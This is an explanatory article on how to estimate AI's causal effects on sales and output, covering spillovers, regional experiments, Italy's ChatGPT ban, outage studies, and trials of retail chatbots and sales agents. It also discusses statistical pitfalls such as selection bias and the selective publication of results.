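Suppose the treatment group and the holdout each have 100,000 customers, and the shop counts customers as engaged if they look at five or more products. Without the assistant, 10,000 customers in each group would be engaged, and 10% of them would buy. Of the other 90,000, 2% would buy. The assistant has no effect on purchases, but it gets 10,000 of these casual customers to look at five or more products. The treatment group now has 20,000 engaged customers who make 1,200 purchases, a conversion rate of 6%, while the holdout's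 engaged customers convert at 10%. The assistant seems to have cut conversion among engaged customers by 40%, although both groups made 2,800 purchases in total. The shop could fairly compare customers who were already engaged before the trial, because the assistant cannot have affected which customers those were.

At The Washington Post, AI answers led readers to open 6% more articles each. Readers searched 29% more often but opened 18% fewer articles per search, so an analyst who compared searches would have wrongly concluded that AI discouraged reading. The comparison per reader is the fair one because the newspaper randomized readers.

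One of Lee and colleagues' own results has a similar weakness. They report that AI answers raised the effective number of topics an individual reader saw from 4.6 to 5.6. The estimate includes only readers who saw at least two items, counting both articles and AI answers. Readers in the treatment group therefore qualified more easily, and some of the increase may come from a different mix of readers. The direction is probably right, since the range of topics also widened when the researchers pooled each group's reading.

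## Regional experiments and spillovers

A trial that randomizes individuals can mislead when there are spillovers, such as when people compete for the same customers. Suppose 100 sellers on an online marketplace each make $100 a day in sales, and a random half of them get an AI tool that writes better product descriptions. Shoppers spend no more than before, but some switch to the sellers with the tool, who now make $110 each, while the others make $90. The trial shows a gain of 22%, because $110 is 22% more than $90, but total sales are still $10,000 a day.

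A larger trial would produce the same error. If no seller had the tool, each would have earned $100, so the holdout's $90 is not the counterfactual. The sellers with the tool did gain $10 each, but only because the others lacked it. If the marketplace gives the tool to all 100 sellers, nobody has an advantage and each earns $100 again.

Economists call this kind of spillover displacement. Other spillovers lead trials to understate a tool's benefit. If workers with an AI tool raise their output from 100 to 110, and the tips they share raise their colleagues' output from 100 to 104, the trial shows a gain of about 6% instead of 10%. Spillovers inside a firm can also exaggerate a gain, for example when developers with AI submit so much code that reviewers take longer to get to other developers' work.

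A common remedy is to randomize units large enough to contain most of the people who affect one another. If sellers compete only within their own town, the marketplace can give the tool to every seller in half the towns. Average sales then stay at $100 per seller in both halves, so the trial correctly finds no effect on total sales.

### How a regional experiment works

Vaver and Koehler (2011), in *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments*, describe the method that Google developed for advertising. It does not require tracking individuals, so a company can measure purchases made in physical shops or by people who use several devices. A grocery chain could use the same steps to measure whether an AI assistant in its delivery app raises sales.

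The chain first divides its market into areas in which it can switch the assistant on and record sales separately. Postcodes are usually too small, because people cross their boundaries and location data are imprecise. American advertisers often use the 210 media markets defined by Nielsen, an audience-research company.

Next, the chain ranks the areas by past sales, pairs neighbours in the ranking and randomly picks one area in each pair to get the assistant. Pairing prevents most of the big cities from landing in one group by chance. Vaver and Koehler found that grouping areas by size narrowed the confidence interval by 10% or more.

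The experiment then runs through three periods. In the pre-test period no area has the assistant, in the test period half of them do, and in the cool-down period the chain switches it off but keeps counting sales to catch delayed effects. In Google's examples, extra clicks stopped as soon as the extra ad spending did, but extra sales in physical shops continued for a while.

The analyst estimates the effect with a regression across areas:

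test-period sales = a + b × pre-test sales + r × extra spending

Extra spending is what the chain spent on the assistant in that area, which is zero in the control areas. The numbers a and b capture how sales would have changed anyway, for example because of Christmas, and r is the incremental revenue per dollar spent. Suppose sales in the control areas rise by 4%. We would then expect an area that sold $1 million before the test to sell $1.04 million without the assistant. If it sells $1.07 million with the assistant, which cost $10,000 there, the return is $3 per dollar. The regression makes this comparison for all areas at once. It gives large areas less weight per dollar of sales, because their sales swing by more dollars and would otherwise dominate the estimate.

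One of Google's advertisers used the method to measure how many clicks its search ads added. Google's ad system reported a cost of $2.40 per click, but each additional click cost $3 because a fifth of the paid clicks replaced free clicks on the ordinary search results. Some purchases made through a shop's AI assistant may similarly replace purchases that customers would have made through the search box, and a regional experiment would not count these as part of the assistant's effect.

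### The cost of having few areas

Regional experiments are imprecise because there are few areas to randomize. Suppose sales growth typically varies by five percentage points from area to area. The power formula given earlier implies that an experiment with 210 areas would have an 80% chance of detecting a lift of about 2%, while one with 20 areas would need a lift of more than 6% for the same chance. Having more customers in each area helps only up to a point, since a heatwave or a rival's new shop affects everyone there.

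A company can predict how precise its experiment will be. Vaver and Koehler split past sales data into mock pre-test and test periods, randomly assign the areas many times, and calculate how wide the confidence interval would be. In their example, the predicted width was close to the width in the real experiment.

Areas also differ greatly, and no other American media market is much like New York. *Optimized Supergeo Design* (Shaw, 2025) describes two ways to handle this. One is trimming, which drops badly matched pairs, but the result may then not apply to the areas that were hardest to match. The other keeps every area by combining some into "supergeos", for example by matching New York with Los Angeles and Chicago together.

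Finding the best grouping of 210 areas can take a computer weeks. Shaw's shortcut takes less than a second, but in simulations its typical error was 7% larger than from randomizing individual areas, a difference that could be due to chance. Grouping improves the balance between the treatment and control groups but leaves fewer units to randomize, so it may not make the estimate more precise.

The regression across areas is unreliable when there are only a few areas. *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework* (Kerman, Wang, and Vaver, 2017) uses variation over time instead. It estimates from pre-test data how the treated group's sales move with the control group's, then predicts what the treated group would have sold during the test without the treatment. Another option is to rotate areas between test and control over several periods, as in *Periodic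 Measurement of Advertising Effectiveness Using Multiple-Test-Period Geo Experiments* (Vaver and Koehler, 2012).

A company that launches in a single city can use synthetic control, which builds the counterfactual from a weighted average of other cities. Suppose that in the year before a launch in Lyon, weekly sales there closely followed 60% of sales in Toulouse plus 40% of sales in Nantes. After the launch, weekly sales are €100,000 in Toulouse and €150,000 in Nantes, so the estimate for Lyon without the launch is €120,000. If actual sales in Lyon are €126,000, the estimated lift is 5%.

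The analyst runs placebo tests, which repeat the calculation for cities that did not get the assistant, to judge whether chance could explain the gap. Lyon's gap would be the largest among 20 cities by chance about one time in 20, which corresponds to the 5% significance level. With only ten cities, that chance rises to one in ten. The method also assumes that the cities would have kept moving together without the assistant, which is doubtful if the company chose Lyon because it expected sales there to grow quickly.

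### Teams, on-off periods and varied shares

Spillovers can also cross regional boundaries. Within a firm, a trial can randomize whole teams, but this takes more workers because members of a team resemble each other. If a fifth of the variation in output lies between teams, a trial with teams of ten needs 2.8 times as many workers as one that randomizes individuals. Penda Health gained precision by randomizing clinicians rather than whole clinics, but clinicians without the alerts could learn from colleagues who had them.

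Some experiments treat a whole city as a single unit. Suppose a delivery firm tests an AI system for assigning couriers by randomly splitting orders between the AI and the old system. The AI may take the nearest couriers for its own orders and leave distant ones for the rest. AI orders then arrive in 25 minutes and the others in 35, although all would have taken 30 without the AI. The firm can instead run a switchback experiment, randomly choosing whether the AI or the old system serves the entire city in each two-hour period.

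The main difficulty is carry-over, since couriers start each period where they ended the last one. The firm can ignore the first 20 minutes after a switch or make the periods longer, but either choice leaves it with less data. Switchbacks can't measure effects that build up slowly. If reliable deliveries in March make a customer loyal, that customer will keep ordering in April whichever system is running.

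Neither design shows how much of a treated person's gain comes at the expense of others. To measure this, researchers have to vary the share of people treated across markets. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a French scheme that offered intensive job counselling to young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to treat (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly selected which job seekers to offer counselling. About a third of those offered it took it up.

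After eight months, job seekers who were offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who were not. But those who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in areas where nobody was. The net gain from an offer was therefore only about 0.4 points, and most of the apparent benefit came from the control group doing worse. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have made only the first comparison and concluded that the counselling was a success.

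J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized evaluations, reports that the loss to untreated job seekers reached 7.7 points in the most competitive markets. It also reports that the gains from counselling were gone after twelve months, so the scheme mainly changed who found a job first.

The evidence for displacement is only suggestive. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level. Displacement would be expected to grow with the share of job seekers treated, but the loss did not clearly do so. Crépon and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have lacked the statistical power to detect this pattern, even with nearly 30,000 people. Some of the loss may also have fallen on ineligible job seekers, whom the study did not follow. An AI study that aims to measure displacement would have to be at least as ambitious.

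### When every applicant uses AI

AI tools that write job applications could cause the same problem. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs and a random half of them get the tool. If 13 people with the tool and 7 without it are hired, the tool appears to raise an applicant's chance of being hired by 86%. But there are only 20 jobs, so if all 100 applicants had the tool, their average chance would still be 20%.

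Some applicants may end up worse off than if the tool did not exist. A carefully written letter can show an employer that the applicant writes well and wants this particular job. If anyone can produce such a letter in a minute, employers learn less from it and may rely more on grades or personal contacts, so applicants whose letters used to stand out lose their advantage. Giving up the tool would still hurt them, because their letters would look clumsy next to everyone else's.

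Displacement may be only partial, because better applications could help employers fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant or find people who stay longer. A job site could test this with the French design, by offering the tool to a different share of applicants in each city and comparing the total number of jobs filled. The gain in interviews for individual users would be easiest for the site to measure, but it would not show whether more jobs were filled overall.

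### Which AI systems suit regional tests

Regional experiments suit AI systems that a firm can switch on in one place and whose effects mostly stay there. Grocery delivery, home repairs and taxi services are good candidates, because their customers and workers are local. So are bank branches, clinics and shops where staff use the AI system, as long as managers don't move staff between treated and untreated sites during the test.

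Regional experiments are poorly suited to a nationwide online marketplace. If the marketplace gives a sales tool to all sellers in half the states, they will take customers from sellers in the other half, and the comparison will overstate the tool's effect on total sales, just as it would if individual sellers were randomized. Randomizing product categories would work better, since a seller of tents competes mainly with other sellers of tents. General-purpose chatbots are even harder to study regionally because they are available everywhere at once, and someone in a control region can easily use a different chatbot.

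There seem to be very few published results from regional rollouts of AI. Heusch (2026), in *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments*, notes that many companies routinely run regional experiments on their marketing, so they have the skills to run them on AI too. But a software company gains little from delaying a launch in half the country, and it has no obligation to publish the results of any regional test it runs. Researchers have therefore turned to occasions when people in one place suddenly lost access to AI.

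### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and access returned on 28 April. Italian users did not choose to lose access, so this natural experiment removed much of the selection bias that affects comparisons of users with non-users.

The first results on Italy's ChatGPT ban came within three weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among developers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks jumped at the same time, and Kreitmeir and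 Raschky suspected that developers had lost time setting them up.

The evidence for this result was weak. Only 2.4% of these developers released anything on a given day, and the researchers found no significant effect on three broader measures of activity or on developers without an affiliation. Only one of their eight estimates for those two days was significant. If the ban had no effect and the estimates were independent, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one would be significant.

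*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the first version of the study, used more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of Italy's ChatGPT ban. It found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. But their measure of experience is crude because it counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced.

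In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over four months instead of two weeks and reached different conclusions. They compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and led developers to take up fewer new programming languages. Access to ChatGPT raised output most for beginners, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to see the effect on software projects, which go through repeated rounds of writing, testing and feedback.

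The longer window is an advantage, but it also leaves more time for other events to affect Italy differently from its neighbours. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy but not in France. Losing one of about 19 working days is a 5% reduction, nearly as large as the measured effect, so the comparison needs to adjust carefully for public holidays.

Both studies have tens of thousands of developers but only one treated country. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat the developers as independent observations, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow if something else affected Italian developers that week. They also ran placebo tests, pretending that the ban had begun a week earlier or in the week before Easter 2022, and found no similar pattern. This is reassuring, but two dates are too few to show how much activity in Italy normally diverges from activity in other countries.

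Spillovers can also cross national borders. In one check on the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian developers with other Europeans working on the same project. This holds the project's difficulty constant, but if a French colleague took over work that an Italian could no longer finish, the colleague's output would rise and the ban would look more harmful than it was.

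Such studies also don't usually show who was using AI, or for what. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that researchers using natural experiments often lack data on individual tasks. The 6.4% fall is therefore an average over users and non-users. If a quarter of developers relied on ChatGPT at the time, and only they were affected, their output would have fallen by about 26%. That would be a large drop from losing a four-month-old chatbot, especially as GitHub's own AI coding assistant remained available in Italy.

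The ban also affected share prices. Mirova, an asset manager, summarizes a study by Bertomeu and colleagues in which the shares of Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of similar European firms. Lost output in April cannot explain a gap that large, since a month's profit is only about 0.6% of the value of a firm worth 15 times its yearly profit. Investors may have feared a lasting ban or stricter rules, so the figure reflects their expectations more than what the tool was producing.

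Together, the studies of the ban do not even establish whether ChatGPT helped or hindered less experienced developers in 2023. They provide very little evidence about the AI coding agents that developers use now.

### Service outages

Technical failures interrupt access more often than governments do. An outage usually affects all regions at once, so researchers compare the same people or markets at different times, much as in a switchback experiment. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages during US stock trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares each stock's trading in every five-minute interval of an outage with its trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

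Trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume during ChatGPT outages, according to researchers at Singapore Management University. This suggests that many investors were already using ChatGPT for their work. But some may have just waited and traded later. The estimate could also be too low if major news both increased trading and overloaded ChatGPT.

Outages can help separate the effect of AI from the quality of the firms that use it. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3–5% a year higher than funds that did not. Better-run funds may have been quicker to adopt it, so the paper also used ChatGPT outages, which the funds did not control, as a source of variation. An outage does not change how well a fund is run, so if an adopter's advantage shrinks during one, ChatGPT probably contributed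 to that advantage.

Using outages to measure the impact of AI is becoming harder as people gain access to several AI services. If a user can switch to a rival within a minute, an outage measures only how much better the usual service is than the next best. One response is to study several providers together. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a paper that combines outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

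### Losing AI and never having had it

A short loss of access can make an AI system look less valuable than it is. People postpone the tasks it is good at, find a way around the block or rely on work they already did with its help. They may also keep some of what they learned from using it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports an experiment in which participants who had used an AI assistant did no worse than the control group on follow-up questions without it, and those with less education did slightly better.

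Heusch describes a similar delay in advertising. When a company stops its ads in some regions, sales there fall gradually because people remember the earlier ads. If the benefits of an AI tool faded in the same way, with 70% carrying over from each week to the next, only 30% of the tool's full effect would be visible in the first week without it, and an average of 56% would be visible over a four-week ban. A study of the first few days would then miss most of the effect.

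Suddenly losing an AI tool can also do more damage than never having had it, because people have organized their work around it. A software team that relies on an AI agent for testing may have moved its human testers to other jobs. If the agent goes down for a week, the team cannot release anything, whereas a team that had never used the agent would still have its testers.

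## What randomized trials show about AI and sales

The broadest set of published trials comes from one company, an online retail platform with buyers in more than 100 countries. It tested generative AI in seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024. Fang, Yuan and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025). Their June 2026 revision, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, keeps the main results but makes weaker claims about them.

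### Seven experiments at one retailer

Six of the trials randomized customers, and the one on ad titles randomized products. Each control group got whatever the platform had offered before, which differed a great deal between trials.

| AI application | What the control group got | Sample | Change in sales (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-sale chatbot | A message that no service was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% (5 to 28) |
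| Search queries | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% (0.1 to 5.7) |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, if there was any | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% (0.4 to 3.7) |
| Marketing messages | Human-written messages | 13.7 million customers | +1.6% (−4.7 to 7.9) |
| Google ad titles | The sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5% (−12.3 to 3.3) |
| Chargeback disputes | Human staff, mostly using templates | About 30,000 customers | No sales data |
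| Live chat translation | English-speaking agents, no translation | About 200,000 customers | No sales data |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. For the last two trials, the company's own analysts reported that live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2% and that the success rate in chargeback disputes, in which a buyer asks the bank to reverse a payment, was 15% higher.

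Sales rose significantly in three of the five trials with sales data. The other two results are compatible with no effect or with changes of several percent in either direction. The trial of marketing messages included 13.7 million customers, but this was too few to determine the effect on sales, because only 0.14% of customers bought anything and most of the treatment group never got an AI-written message. The share of customers who bought something rose significantly, though, by 3%.

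The AI model for ad titles had no special training in advertising. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model removed phrases such as "New Arrival" that catch shoppers' attention, or that Google's algorithm showed the AI-written titles less often.

The gains seem to depend heavily on what AI replaced. The search trial covered Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the platform's usual translation handled poorly. Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no descriptive text. In the English-language part of that trial, AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products with fewer than 50 words of text and had no significant effect on the rest.

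### The gain from answering at all

The chatbot had the largest effect partly because the alternative was poor. The platform used its human agents mainly for problems after a sale, so customers in the control group who asked a question before buying got an automatic message that service was unavailable. That message may have put some people off, which would inflate the chatbot's measured effect. The 16.3% applies only to customers who asked a question, not to everyone who shopped.

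The platform also tested human agents, with and without the chatbot. The published averages imply that human agents alone raised sales by about 12% over no service, roughly three quarters of the chatbot's 16.3% gain. Sales with the chatbot were 3.7% higher than with human agents, but the interval runs from −6% to +14%, which is too wide to establish that the two are equally good. A chatbot that passed unresolved questions to a human raised sales by 25% over no service and by 11.5% over human agents alone, though the second result is significant only at the 10% level. For a shop that already answers questions before a sale, the comparisons with human agents are the relevant ones.

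### How the $5 estimate was built

Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the applications together add about $5 in sales per customer per year. They multiply each effect by the number of times its trial period fits into a year, then add up the results.

| AI application | Effect per customer during the trial | Periods per year | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-sale chatbot | $0.274 | 6 | $1.64 |
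| Search queries | $0.0648 | 40.6 | $2.63 |
| Product descriptions | $0.0104 | 52.1 | $0.54 |
| Marketing messages | $0.001005 | 365 | $0.37 |
| Total | | | $5.18 |

A lower estimate of the total is $4.63. It is based on the chatbot's gain over human agents, with human backup, and does not scale up the effect of the marketing messages to account for customers who never received one.

The calculation assumes that every customer asks a pre-sale question every two months. If only one in ten did, the total would fall from $5.18 to $3.70. Half of the total comes from search, where the calculation applies the effect measured in three poorly served languages to all customers. The confidence interval for search alone runs from 13 cents to $5.13 a year.

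The total also includes the marketing messages, whose effect on sales was not significant, but excludes the ad titles, whose estimated effect was negative. The revision justifies the exclusion by calling the ad titles a bad case that the platform can readily improve. It also notes that the calculation assumes constant effects all year and no overlap between applications.

According to Fang and colleagues, the $5 equals roughly 5.5–6.2% of the growth in e-commerce revenue per user between 2023 and 2024. The percentage is a share of growth, so it doesn't mean that AI raised sales by 5.5–6.2%.

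### From sales to productivity

The first version of the paper equated the sales gains with gains in total factor productivity, which is how much output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It uses a standard formula:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

If capital and labour stay the same and output rises by 2.9%, total factor productivity must have risen by 2.9%. Prices did not change either, so the paper treated higher sales as higher output. A Columbia Business School article also describes the increases as "real productivity gains".

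The revision refers to sales instead and explains that the researchers cannot calculate a return on investment because they did not observe the full costs of equipment, engineering, running the models and reorganizing work. The first version treated these costs as negligible because the platform already owned the infrastructure. But requests to its AI tools grew from about 50 million a day in mid-2024 to more than a billion a day a year later. The revision interprets this growth as a sign that the benefits exceed the costs, which is plausible, but firms also expand AI systems because they expect benefits later.

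A productivity claim also has to account for the cost of obtaining, storing and shipping the extra goods. If the platform keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar after those costs, $5 in extra sales leaves it with 50 cents, and it still has to pay for the AI out of that.

The extra sales benefit the economy only if they don't come at other sellers' expense. The revision finds no significant change in what customers bought elsewhere on the platform, but a drop of a cent or two per customer would be hard to detect. It could not test whether customers simply bought earlier than they would have, and it had no data on rival shops. The first version attributed the gains to an expanding market, but the revision no longer presents that explanation as certain. It also finds that most differences between small and large sellers are not significant, although customers with few past purchases still gain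 more than others.

AI can shift many sales from one product to another without increasing total sales. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book, with a random fifth of the books sponsored. Of the people using a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote them. Participants could then swap their book for $1, and the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the groups. The chatbot would therefore have nearly tripled sales of sponsored books, while total sales might not have changed.

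### A sales agent on 100 websites

The largest recent trial, reported in *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), measured revenue across whole websites. It tested Javo, an AI sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, no agent or, on 20 sites, human chat.

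On the 85 sites that sell directly, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% interval: 5.1% to 14.9%). Across all 100 sites, the share of visitors who bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead was 8.0% higher. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the 92% of visitors who never sent a message. Revenue is net of refunds and cancellations.

Tannenbaum also reports that visitors who chatted with Javo converted at a rate 21.6% higher than those who chatted with the GPT-5.2 agent. The model could not affect who started a chat, which avoids the selection bias that usually comes from comparing only engaged visitors. Both agents had the same button, greeting and notice that the visitor was talking to an AI, and visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything to them. As expected, almost the same share of visitors started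 a chat in both groups, 8.07% and 8.06%. The comparison is valid only if the analysis also keeps everyone who sent a first message, including people who left after one bad answer.

The comparison with human agents lacks this protection, because the two chat windows looked different from the start and only 5.8% of visitors in the human group began a chat. Among visitors who chatted, 11.26% converted with Javo and 11.20% with humans, but the two sets of chatters may have been different kinds of people. The cost difference is much clearer, at 6 cents per conversation for Javo and $3.40 for a human.

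Some of the trial's results are hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent. This implies that the GPT-5.2 agent cut revenue by about 6%, which the study does not discuss. The two agents differed only for visitors who chatted, so the whole 16.9% gap must come from those visitors. With a 21.6% difference in conversion and orders of equal size, they would have to bring in about 78% of all revenue, although they are only 8% of visitors. Larger orders with Javo could explain part of this discrepancy.

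The study had no outside statistical review or public registration. Its design is sound, but the 10% figure needs confirmation from a trial the vendor does not run.

### Livestreams, recommendations, ads and prices

Trials of other AI systems have mostly found smaller increases in sales. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, Wang, Huang and colleagues ran a randomized trial of an assistant that answers viewers' questions during livestream sales. Sales rose by 3.00% and the rate of returned products fell by 12.55%, even though the assistant sometimes disrupted the livestream. The drop in returns may matter more than the extra sales. If customers normally return 20% of purchases by value, the two effects together would raise sales after returns by about 6%.

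*RedMall* (2026) reports that in a seven-day trial of a generative recommendation system, the value of goods sold rose by 1.08% and the number of daily buyers by 0.95%. The system helps choose the products that later stages of the software rank. Such a change probably has less room to raise sales than adding a chatbot to a shop that had none, but a 1% increase can be worth a lot to a large platform.

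Most of the evidence on AI-written advertising measures clicks rather than sales. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) randomized 34,849 US advertisers in early 2024 between two AI models that suggest ad texts. Meta had trained the newer model on data about which ads people clicked, and it raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% with an interval from just under 1% to 13%.

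Because the control group used an older AI model, the trial does not show whether AI writes better ads than people do. Advertisers with the newer model also used 18.5% more versions of their texts. Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the lift may come from the extra versions. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured clicks rather than purchases, which were too rare and noisy. In the earlier Google trials, extra visitors were less likely to buy than ordinary ones.

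Studies comparing AI ads with human ones are harder to interpret. AdNews' *Study* (2026) describes research commissioned by Taboola, an advertising company, in which AI ads had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human ads. This 17% gap came from ads that were already running, and AI and human ads performed about equally under the strictest statistical controls.

INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports a larger gap in one company's Instagram campaign, 0.98% for AI-generated ads against 0.65% for a professional designer's. Software searched for the best-performing AI images, so the result combines AI design with a selection process that the designer's work may not have had.

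The experiments on pricing take place in the laboratory. Participants in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) run competing firms and can take an algorithm's advice or let it set their prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants design pricing rules, and some get a hint that two sellers can both earn more if they start with high prices and match each other. Such experiments can test whether algorithms help sellers keep prices high. In a revenue trial at one shop, those higher prices would look like a success, although the gain would come at customers' expense.

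### Trials beside company announcements

Amazon's 60% gap for Rufus users and Adobe's 72% gap for AI visits are several times larger than any sales lift in these trials. The Javo trial shows how such a gap can arise even when an agent works. Visitors who chatted with Javo on the 20 sites with human chat converted at 11.26%, while Tannenbaum had assumed a 2.2% rate for all visitors when planning the trial. A company comparing these rates could claim that its agent multiplies conversion by five, but the randomized comparison found a lift of 8%.

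That 8% is an average over all visitors, so the lift among people who chat is larger. At a base rate of 2.2%, an 8% lift adds 0.18 purchases per 100 visitors. About eight of the 100 chat, and their 11.26% conversion rate gives 0.91 purchases. If Javo affects only the people who chat, they would have made 0.73 purchases without it, so their lift is about 24%. This estimate is rough because it combines a planning assumption with results from different sets of sites, but it is close to the 21.7% rise in conversion that Fang and colleagues found for their chatbot.

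Tannenbaum instead divides the 10.0% revenue lift by the 8.07% who chatted and gets 124%, but rightly calls this an illustration, not a causal effect. The division would give the true lift only if people who chat would otherwise spend no more than the average visitor.

Montelli (2026), writing for the software company Gorgias in *AI shopping assistants are now officially influencing sales*, reports that orders "influenced" by the company's assistant were 47% larger than the same shops' other online orders. In the retail trial, however, the average order was 4.5% smaller with the chatbot than with no service (interval −12% to +3%). The Gorgias difference may arise because shoppers ask more questions before buying expensive things. The trial's figure is also imperfect, because it covers only people who bought, and the chatbot changed who bought.

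Gorgias credits its assistant with only 1.9% of the shops' online revenue. Even if the assistant caused all of those sales, it would raise revenue by only about 2%, unless it also affected orders that Gorgias doesn't credit to it. This is another reason to want a second trial of an agent like Javo before relying on a 10% lift.

The trials don't provide a rule for correcting company figures. Amazon's 60% is about four times the 16.3% lift from the retail chatbot, 20 times the lift from better search, and more than 50 times the lift in *RedMall*. None of these ratios applies to Rufus, because the trials tested different products on different customers. The retail chatbot replaced an apology in 2023, while Rufus works alongside a mature search engine and uses newer models. The lift can also vary within one system. Wang and colleagues found that their assistant worked best for products that buyers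 were unsure about.

Sales can also depend on whether a company discloses that its system is an AI. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 experiment in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. That result may no longer hold, since Javo identified itself as an AI from the start.

Only a randomized trial of Rufus would dependably correct estimates of its effect on sales. Yan and colleagues recommend randomized trials for shopping assistants in general, but warn that access to an assistant may also change how customers use ordinary search. The trial would therefore have to count all purchases, not just those that follow a chat.

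### Which tests firms run and publish

Firms choose which AI applications to test and start with the ones they expect to work. The retailer's managers picked the seven workflows they considered most promising based on feasibility, cost and likely gains. By 2025 the company used generative AI in more than 60 workflows, and the average lift in the others could be quite different.

The sites in the Javo trial were also far from typical. All 100 had agreed to take part, and many came through Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies. The selection favoured businesses whose customers ask many questions before they buy, such as furniture shops and island resorts. A shop whose customers have few questions, such as one that sells batteries, would probably benefit less.

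Selection also occurs when firms decide which results to publish. All five results in *RedMall* are significant at the 5% level. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes AI systems on Alibaba's marketplace for industrial goods, helpfully separates randomized results from observational ones. But every randomized result it reports is significant at the 1% level, and it omits the baseline figures as commercially confidential. The published results would look the same whether everything worked or the company left out weaker results.

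Leaving out weak results exaggerates the average lift even when every published trial is sound. Suppose a firm tests many features that each raise sales by 1%, and each trial has a standard error of half a percentage point. If the firm publishes only gains that are significant at the 1% level, about 28% of the trials qualify, and their average measured lift is 1.6%.

Registering a trial publicly before it starts makes it harder to drop or reinterpret a disappointing result. Salvi and colleagues predicted in their registration that chatbots would raise the share of people who kept their book, and they reported that this did not happen. Tannenbaum also promised to report failures, but without a public registration nobody can check the original plan. For the comparison with human agents, the plan in the paper allows Javo's conversion rate to be up to 10% lower, while the results use a limit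 of 7%. Javo passes under both limits, but the paper does not explain the change.

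## What trials show about AI and workers' output

Most field evidence on AI and workers' output comes from customer support and software development, where companies already log every chat and code change. Estimates range from a 26% increase in completed tasks to a 19% increase in the time tasks take. Much of this spread comes from differences in the tools, workers and outcomes studied, and some of it is chance.

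### A staggered rollout in customer support

One of the best-known studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), is not a randomized trial. It covers 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. Some of them got an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

Agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the training, so sessions were small, and managers decided who attended each one. The staggered rollout allows a difference-in-differences comparison. If one agent got the assistant in November and a teammate got it in January, the analyst compares how much each agent's output changed between October and December.

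To estimate an AI assistant's effect, researchers can compare how much output changed for an agent who has the assistant and for one who doesn't. This works if both agents' output would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. If managers first gave the assistant to agents who were already improving quickly, the estimate is too high.

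The published averages show that agents who got the assistant were already more productive than those who never got it. They resolved 2.0 problems an hour beforehand and 2.5 afterward, while those who never got it resolved 1.7. Part of the 47% gap between 2.5 and 1.7 therefore reflects selection. Adjusting only for date and location gives a gain of 24%. Comparing agents with their own past, and allowing for improvement with experience, gives 15%.

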